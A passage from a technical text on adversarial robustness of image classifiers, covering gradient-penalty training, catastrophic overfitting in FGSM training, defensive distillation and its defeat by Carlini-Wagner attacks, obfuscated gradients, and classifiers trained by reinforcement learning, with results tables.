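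The dispute is therefore partly about the properties of real images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that images don't spread evenly over the available dimensions. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and the correlation increases with resolution, so higher resolution ought to make classification easier. Their enlarged CIFAR-10 images are better evidence, because networks became more vulnerable as each pixel was copied more times, even though each image still contained only 3,072 independent values. The data can't explain that increase in vulnerability, though they might still explain some of the vulnerability at the original size.

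People seem to classify images robustly with few errors, which *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) raises as another objection to the claim that no robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham consider tasks with a robust solution the most interesting for the same reason. Their theorem covers these tasks because it applies to any input distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, likewise treats the spheres result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible.

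The geometric argument explains why most points have an error nearby but, as Montanari and Wu point out, not why a gradient step leads there. The random-network theorems explain both, but only for untrained networks.

### From random to trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 theorem on trained two-layer ReLU networks that fit their training data perfectly, but it applies only when there are at most about $\sqrt{d}$ training examples. For CIFAR-10, that limit is about 55 images, while the training set has 50,000.

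Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks with two to eight layers, which classified MNIST digits as odd or even. They rescaled each image to length 28, the square root of its pixel count, 784. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. This is the right order of magnitude, but all the images had the same number of pixels, so the test can't show how the distance depends on $d$.

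Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured DeepFool perturbations at three image sizes. If trained networks behaved like random ones, the ratio of the perturbation's length to the image's length would shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

| Dataset | Inputs $d$ | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | Average DeepFool perturbation, two networks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 3.6% | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.8% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
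| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 0.26% | 0.19% and 0.27% |

The figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are surprisingly close to $1/\sqrt{d}$, given that the theorems don't specify the constant and DeepFool often finds perturbations larger than the minimum. But from MNIST to ImageNet, the measured perturbations shrink by a factor of at least 40, while $1/\sqrt{d}$ shrinks by a factor of 14. The datasets also differ in ways other than image size. For example, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are many more classes that might be close to each image.

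## Training networks to have small input gradients

If large input gradients let small perturbations change a prediction, training a network to have smaller gradients should increase the smallest perturbation that changes it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this works on CIFAR-10 against attacks of about 1.3/255. For larger attacks, the result also depends on how the gradient changes away from the training images, which a penalty on the gradient at those images doesn't directly control.

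### The penalized loss

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, train networks to minimize

$$L(x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and the norm is the dual of the attack's norm ($\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks).

Training requires differentiating this penalty with respect to the weights, but the penalty already contains a derivative. Drucker and LeCun's double backpropagation first computes the input gradient, then backpropagates through that whole computation to find how each weight affects the gradient's norm. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez later proposed the squared $\ell_2$ penalty as a defence against adversarial examples. According to Finlay and Oberman, experiments with such penalties had given mixed results by 2019 and had not matched multi-step adversarial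 training.

Squaring the norm corresponds to an attacker who can use a perturbation of any size $t$ but has $t^2/(2a)$ subtracted from the gain in loss, where $a$ is a constant. To first order, the net gain is $t\|g\|_* - t^2/(2a)$, which is largest at $t = a\|g\|_*$, where it equals $\tfrac{a}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. A fixed budget for the perturbation's size leads to the unsquared norm instead. Finlay and Oberman prefer the soft limit set by the quadratic term because training against a fixed budget can overlook an adversarial example just outside it.

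### Estimating the penalty by finite differences

Double backpropagation is slow on large networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate the gradient's norm from two values of the loss. Let $d$ be the gradient divided by its length, and $h$ a small step:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

An ordinary backward pass computes $d$, which the training code then treats as a constant. A second one computes the derivatives of the right-hand side with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. For the $\ell_1$ penalty, the step follows the sign of the gradient instead.

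The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Squared $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| 7-step PGD at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| 7-step PGD at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

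The penalty was nearly as good as adversarial training at 2/255, in half the time, but clearly worse at 8/255.

On ImageNet, a squared $\ell_2$ penalty increased the average $\ell_2$ norm of the smallest perturbation found, from 0.55 to 1.75. Training took 33.9 hours on four consumer graphics cards, versus 20.3 hours for ordinary training. The clean error rose from 6.9% to 10.3%, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the error fell from 90.2% to 52.8% at 2/255 but was still 95.9% at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman didn't train an ImageNet network on PGD examples for comparison because it would have taken too long.

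They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with PGD and three other methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. That was a careful test for 2019, but AutoAttack, which didn't exist yet, might have found smaller perturbations.

### When curvature cancels the gain

A small gradient at the image isn't enough if the gradient grows quickly nearby. The next term of the expansion describes this growth:

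$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The margin has the same kind of expansion.

Suppose an image has a margin of 1, which falls in a straight line by 50 per unit of $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. The minimal perturbation is 1/50 = 0.02, or about 5/255. A gradient penalty then halves the slope to 25, so the first-order estimate doubles to 0.04. But if the new network's margin is also curved, and along the attack direction equals

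$$m(t) = 1 - 25t - 1250t^2$$

then it reaches zero at $t = 0.02$, where each of the two terms removes 0.5. The true distance is half the first-order estimate, and the network is no more robust than before.

Finlay and Oberman correct the estimate for this error. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the margin can fall below its first-order prediction within a distance $\varepsilon$. They prove that the minimal perturbation is at least $\varepsilon$ if

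$$\frac{m(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_*} \ge \varepsilon$$

If no other direction is worse, $\omega(\varepsilon)$ in the example is $1250\varepsilon^2$, and the condition holds for $\varepsilon$ up to exactly 0.02. A robust network therefore needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small approximation error.

Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a real network, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling, which means their figures are not guarantees. For the penalized CIFAR-10 network in the table, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

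They also point out that finite differences penalize some curvature, because the loss at $x + hd$ includes the second-order term. But their step of $h = 0.01$ is the length of the whole perturbation. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by less than 0.05/255 (if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The penalty may therefore miss most of the curvature that matters when each value can change by 8/255.

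### Penalizing curvature and non-linearity

Other methods look further from the image. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and other colleagues proposed curvature regularization, which penalizes the change in the loss gradient between the image and a nearby point in the FGSM direction. Chongli Qin and colleagues proposed local linearity regularization in the same year. It searches the allowed box for the perturbation where the first-order prediction is most wrong, and penalizes the error there:

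$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\,\big|$$

This search takes several steps, so the method needs about as much computation as PGD training, according to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020). Andriushchenko and Flammarion also judged that neither method had produced more robust networks than standard adversarial training.

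Raising the learning rate might reduce curvature with less computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that this has a similar effect and adds almost no computation, but they study how stable the explanations of a network's predictions are, not the predictions themselves.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Curvature can also make adversarial training fail. Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, but FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the box only if the gradient is constant throughout it. Eric Wong and colleagues noticed that a network trained this way can lose its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the data), and named the effect catastrophic overfitting.

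Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are almost perpendicular. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, and around epoch 23 the network changed as follows.

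| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This network had learned to classify the one perturbed image that FGSM produces, but other images in the same box still fooled it. A developer who tested it only with FGSM would wrongly conclude that its robustness had doubled.

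To remedy this, Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the box. They thought this helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by moving every PGD training example to a corner of the box, where FGSM examples also lie. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety evidently wasn't important.

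They argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter in $\ell_2$, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. With the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend for a budget of 8/255, the perturbation is typically as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that plain step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start. A plain step of the full 8/255 reached only 36.4%, even though they stopped all three runs before any collapse. The random start only postpones collapse to larger budgets. Without early stopping, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

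The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. On a clean image, its output was negative at most positions, so most of its ReLU units were off, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on.

A simplified case shows why this changes the gradient so much. Suppose the filter covers 1,000 positions with equal output weights, and 10 units are active on the clean image. With noise, 500 are active, including the original 10. The cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is then $10/\sqrt{10 \times 500} = 0.14$. In the actual network, removing the noise-sensitive filter raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, no individual filter was found to be responsible for the collapse.

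### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore add a penalty, GradAlign, to FGSM training:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. Multiplying the gradients by a constant leaves this penalty unchanged, so it controls how much they turn, not how large they are.

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It brought the robust accuracy of FGSM training close to that of 10-step PGD training, but made FGSM training about three times slower because the penalty requires double backpropagation. Without GradAlign, the gap was large at high budgets. At 16/255, FGSM training with a random start and early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for 10-step PGD training. These figures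 come from PGD attacks with 50 steps and 10 restarts on 1,000 images, so AutoAttack would probably lower them somewhat.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, report that aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients takes half of GradAlign's training time and gives better results. They also report that adding noise to the training images prevents the collapse without any alignment penalty.

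### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

The strongest evidence for gradient penalties comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on clean ImageNet images with the loss

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 4/255, converted to the scale of the network's inputs. Apart from the factor of 1.2, the second term is the first-order rise in loss under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of that size. The table compares the resulting accuracy under AutoAttack with that of the same architecture trained on 3-step PGD examples.

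| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| 3-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. One-step training with FGSM examples and a random start was a poor alternative, because the same architecture began to collapse after epoch 43. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% against FGSM but below 10% against 100-step PGD.

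Several checks make it unlikely that the penalty merely made gradients useless to the attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. The accuracies in the table already account for the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's other attacks increased the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network left the penalized network with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% for perturbations computed on the penalized network itself. If the penalized network's gradients were misleading, the perturbations from the other network would probably have worked better.

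Earlier penalties may have performed worse because of the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with ReLU, which has a kink at zero, and with GELU and SiLU, which are similar but smooth. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | 3-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 30.0% | 32.6% |
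| SiLU | 30.6% | 33.4% |

With ReLU, the penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 16.9%. A penalty on the input gradient isn't differentiable where a ReLU network's gradient jumps, so gradient descent may fail to reduce it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Finlay and Oberman's penalized CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and kept a clean accuracy of about 91%. However, Finlay and Oberman used finite differences, which might handle the jumps better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that even smooth networks failed to train without an adaptive optimizer, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate.

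The gradient at the clean image reveals little about the remaining accuracy gap between the two robust Swin networks. Both had an average $\ell_2$ gradient norm of 0.31 there, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training, and their curvature was nearly the same. But along the attack direction, the penalized network's gradient and curvature grew faster than the other network's, and its average error under a test of local linearity within 4/255 was more than twice as large. This fits the accuracy gap, which was 0.4 points at 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255.

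The gradient's direction may matter as well. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalizing their size. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.0% at 4/255. The gradients may have become smaller anyway, so this doesn't prove that direction alone makes a network robust.

### Training without input gradients

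All these methods differentiate the loss with respect to the input. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) avoid this by finding sensitive directions from the values a ReLU network computes in its forward pass.

Let $z$ be the vector of values entering a layer's ReLU units. Replacing its negative entries with zero has the same effect as removing the part of $z$ that lies along one unit vector $v$:

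$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z, \qquad v \propto z - |z|$$

For example, if $z = (3, -1, -2)$, then $v$ points along $(0, -1, -2)$, and removing the component of $z$ along $v$ leaves $(3, 0, 0)$. The name comes from Householder reflections, which flip a vector across a plane. Here the reflection $I - 2vv^\top$ turns $z$ into $|z|$.

Substituting this expression at every layer splits the network into a fixed linear map (plus constants) and a correction that depends on the input. With $L$ layers of weights, the correction can respond to at most $L-1$ independent input directions. Johnson and Rim's training method works on the output side:

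1. At each hidden layer, compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$, the change that the ReLU units make.
2. Pass this vector through the remaining layers with their ReLU units left out. The result is a direction $\phi$ in the space of class scores.
3. Add $\gamma\phi$ to the network's scores, with $\gamma$ drawn at random between −1 and 1, and penalize any departure from the original prediction.

They tested the idea on a small convolutional network for MNIST, where the expansion gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 10% of the image's length, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of images. Removing the seven directions from its perturbations reduced the success rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

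The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack after training, with budgets as a fraction of the image's $\ell_2$ length.

| Budget | Ordinary | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasize that their method matches 3-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.02. At that budget, even the undefended network is 98.6% accurate under AutoAttack, a strong test, so there is little robustness to gain. At larger budgets the penalty still helps considerably, though less than PGD training. Johnson and Rim attribute the shortfall to the fact that larger perturbations switch many ReLU units, so the directions computed at the clean image no longer describe the network.

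An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD training and about 13.4 for 3-step training. However, they selected their network from 25 training runs with different initial weights, so producing it took much more computation than a single run. They do not claim that the method works on higher-resolution images.

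## Small loss gradients without robustness: defensive distillation and later cases

Multiply every weight of the four-coordinate classifier by 100, and its bias too. The model makes the same predictions as before, and the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes its answer is still 0.2. But the margin at the example input is now 20, so the model gives the wrong class a probability of only about $e^{-20}$, or $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The loss gradient is the margin gradient times this probability, and its $\ell_1$ norm is

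$$\|\nabla_x L\|_1 = (1-p_y)\,\|\nabla_x m\|_1 \approx 2.06 \times 10^{-9} \times 100 \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

The loss must rise by 0.693 to reach the decision boundary. Dividing that by the norm of the loss gradient gives an estimated perturbation of about 3.4 million, though inputs range only from 0 to 1. Dividing the margin by the norm of its own gradient gives the exact perturbation size, 20/100 = 0.2.

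The cause is saturation. As the model becomes more confident, the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks exponentially, while the margin gradient grows only in proportion to the weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, positive numbers much below $10^{-45}$ round to zero, so $e^{-m}$ becomes zero when the margin $m$ reaches about 104. The computed loss gradient is then zero, and an attack that follows it does not change the image.

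This is an extreme form of gradient masking. A defence can cause it by accident and look very strong in tests.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, also set out to make gradients smaller. Their method adapts distillation, a technique for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

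$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at $T = 1$, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T = 10$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. An image of a 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
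3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on an MNIST network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a CIFAR-10 network. With the best settings, the gradients shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$, and the average number of input features the attack had to change rose by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10.

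The gradients are tiny because the last step of the procedure sets the temperature back to 1. During training, the loss depends only on $z/T$, so the network learns scores about $T$ times as large as usual. The scores stay large when the temperature is reset, which has the same effect as multiplying the weights of the four-coordinate classifier by 100. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that the average $\ell_1$ norm of the scores was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. For a single image, increasing the margin by 69 shrinks $1-p_y$ by a factor of $10^{30}$.

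### Attacking the scores

Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids saturation by working on the scores before the softmax. To make the model output a chosen wrong class $t$, it solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is the amount by which class $t$ trails the leading class, and it is zero once $t$ leads. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimizes $w$ instead.

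The constant $c$ balances the size of the perturbation against progress towards the target class $t$. If $c$ is too small, the search stays too close to the original image to reach $t$. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimization steps each. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they found for any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%.

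No single $c$ works well for a saturated loss. The gradients of the distance term and the loss term cancel when $\|\delta\|_2 = c\,\|\nabla f\|_2/2$, so a tiny loss gradient stops the search almost immediately unless $c$ is huge. With cross-entropy as the objective, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore about $2^{19}$, or 500,000, times too large near the boundary.

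They compared seven objectives on undefended networks. For randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, cross-entropy produced perturbations about 25% larger than the difference of scores did. A difference of probabilities succeeded in only 44% of attempts, while the difference of scores always succeeded.

They then attacked networks distilled at $T = 100$. Every earlier attack they tried failed, but theirs succeeded on every image. The table gives the average perturbation for random target classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

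| Size measured as | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $\ell_\infty$ norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations grew by about 80%. But the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation was still only 0.023, or about 6/255, and an 80% increase is negligible compared with a $10^{30}$-fold reduction in the gradient.

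In the original tests on MNIST, raising the temperature lowered the attack's success rate from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$. With the stronger attack, temperature had no visible effect, and its correlation with the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05.

The older attacks failed for more than one reason. L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the scores by $T$ before the softmax, which undoes the saturation. The same correction doesn't make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. One version of the few-pixels attack already used the scores and still failed, because it gives all classes' scores equal weight, even those of classes the model is very unlikely to predict. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences along with the relevant ones.

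An attacker can also fool a distilled network without using its gradients. A positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the score of class $t$ exceeds every other class's score by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner computed such high-confidence examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. At $\kappa = 40$, nearly all of them fooled it. A $\kappa$ of 20 was enough when both networks were ordinary, so distillation made this attack harder but didn't stop it.

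The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

A difference of scores doesn't saturate, but it still depends on their scale. If a developer divided all the scores by an enormous constant, the predictions would stay the same while the gradient rounded to zero. Croce and Hein removed this dependence in AutoAttack by dividing one difference of scores by another:

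$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 12, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −4/10 = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −400/1000, which is still −0.4, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ratio either. The ratio becomes positive when the model misclassifies the image.

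The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. The loss therefore needs at least three classes.

Scale invariance removes the problem that defensive distillation exploited. It doesn't help if the model's computation breaks the gradient before the scores are reached.

### Obfuscated gradients

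By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences with PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and some new defences seemed to withstand both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many of these defences did so by making the gradient unusable. They call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from a defence's design rather than being learned in training. They describe three kinds and a way to overcome each.

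Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. The attacker can get around this by running the model as usual in the forward pass and replacing that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a method Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defences clean up the image before classifying it. The cleaned image is close to the input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Replacing the step in both passes works much less well, because the attack then optimizes against a different model.

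The unscaled four-coordinate classifier shows that a shattered gradient may give little protection. Suppose the original inputs are all multiples of 0.1, and a defence rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classification. Very small changes to the input no longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero. An attacker who ignores the rounding in the backward pass recovers the old gradient, $(0.5, -0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$, which gives the right direction. Moving each coordinate by slightly more than 0.15 is then enough to fool the model, because the defence rounds the change up to 0.2. The attacker needed the full 0.2 without the defence, so the rounding has made the model easier to fool.

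Stochastic gradients arise when the defence randomly transforms the image or randomizes the network itself. A gradient from one random draw may be of little use for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that run the image through many rounds of computation, such as an optimization loop that moves it towards typical images. Backpropagating through every round multiplies many factors, so the gradient can become extremely small or large. The attacker can avoid this with a change of variables, writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker then searches over $z$ without differentiating through the loop.

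Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% within the perturbation limits each paper had set, and broke the seventh partially, reducing accuracy to 55%. Three of the seven were tested without the adversarial training that their developers had proposed adding. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

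The paper also lists five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images;
- random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.

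None of these results could occur if the gradient attack were finding the best perturbation. But a defence can mask gradients without producing any of them, so passing all five tests doesn't show that it is robust.

The problem persisted after 2018. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Perturbations computed on it looked like their target class, which seemed to show that its gradients were meaningful. Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others replied that the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients. They adapted their attacks to both features and removed most of the reported robustness.

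### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) presents disrupted gradients as an advantage. Its image classifiers learn by trial and error. The network guesses a class and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the time it draws the guess from its own probabilities, and otherwise it picks a class uniformly at random. The training loss is the reward times $-\log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the network's probability for the guessed class.

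A correct guess therefore leads to the same update as the cross-entropy loss, and a wrong guess leads to no update. With ten classes, an image whose correct class has probability $p$ contributes to training with probability $0.5p + 0.05$. The method thus amounts to ordinary training that randomly skips images, most often the difficult ones. It is also slow. Zou and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 100, which took about 300 minutes instead of 20 for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. Some of the differences they found might come from the longer training rather than the rewards.

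On clean images, the average $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient was 1.95, only slightly smaller than the 2.16 for ordinary training. During a PGD attack, however, the norm was about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for ordinary training. The gradient's direction was also unstable, with a cosine similarity between consecutive steps of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network, so PGD steps tended to undo earlier ones.

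The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under several attacks. The adversarial training in the last two columns uses FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary + adversarial training | Reinforcement learning + adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
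| Examples computed on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| AutoAttack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

The first row shows two of the five warning signs, despite its apparent success. First, perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduce the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, while a direct attack with full access reduces it only to 55.8%. Second, accuracy falls surprisingly little as the budget grows. In a separate series of tests, it was 71.2% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and still 55.8% at 7.0, which is 14 times as large. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 7.0 changes every value by about 32/255.

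The $\ell_2$ attack seems to have been weak even against the ordinary network, which kept 25.4% accuracy at a budget of 1.0. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.33 on their undefended CIFAR-10 network, even with randomly chosen target classes.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They suggest that its advantage nearly disappears under $\ell_\infty$ attacks because a signed step discards the gradient's magnitude. But their $\ell_2$ step divides the gradient by its length, so it discards the magnitude too. Saturation may be a better explanation. Software for $\ell_2$ attacks usually sets a minimum for the length it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero, so an extremely small gradient shortens an $\ell_2$ step but not a signed one. The paper doesn't test this.

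The AutoAttack results are harder to interpret because the paper gives the budget as 7.0 without naming the norm. The figures are close to those for $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255, so AutoAttack probably used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 7/255. If so, the paper's comparison between PGD and AutoAttack mixes two norms, and the change of norm may account for much of the drop.

The paper also proves a bound on how much PGD can reduce the margin. The bound depends on the distance between the original image and the point PGD has reached, so it is tighter when the steps cancel out. But it covers only the path PGD took, so it holds for a path that doubles back even if a short, straight path would have changed the prediction.

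The combination with adversarial training is more promising. On CIFAR-10 it clearly outperforms adversarial training alone, including under AutoAttack and against perturbations from another network. The advantage is much smaller on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.1%, compared with 14.0% for adversarial training alone. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 8.9% compared with 8.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 45.9%. Zou and colleagues note as a limitation of their study that nobody has yet reported an attack designed for these networks.

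### When loss gradients can be compared

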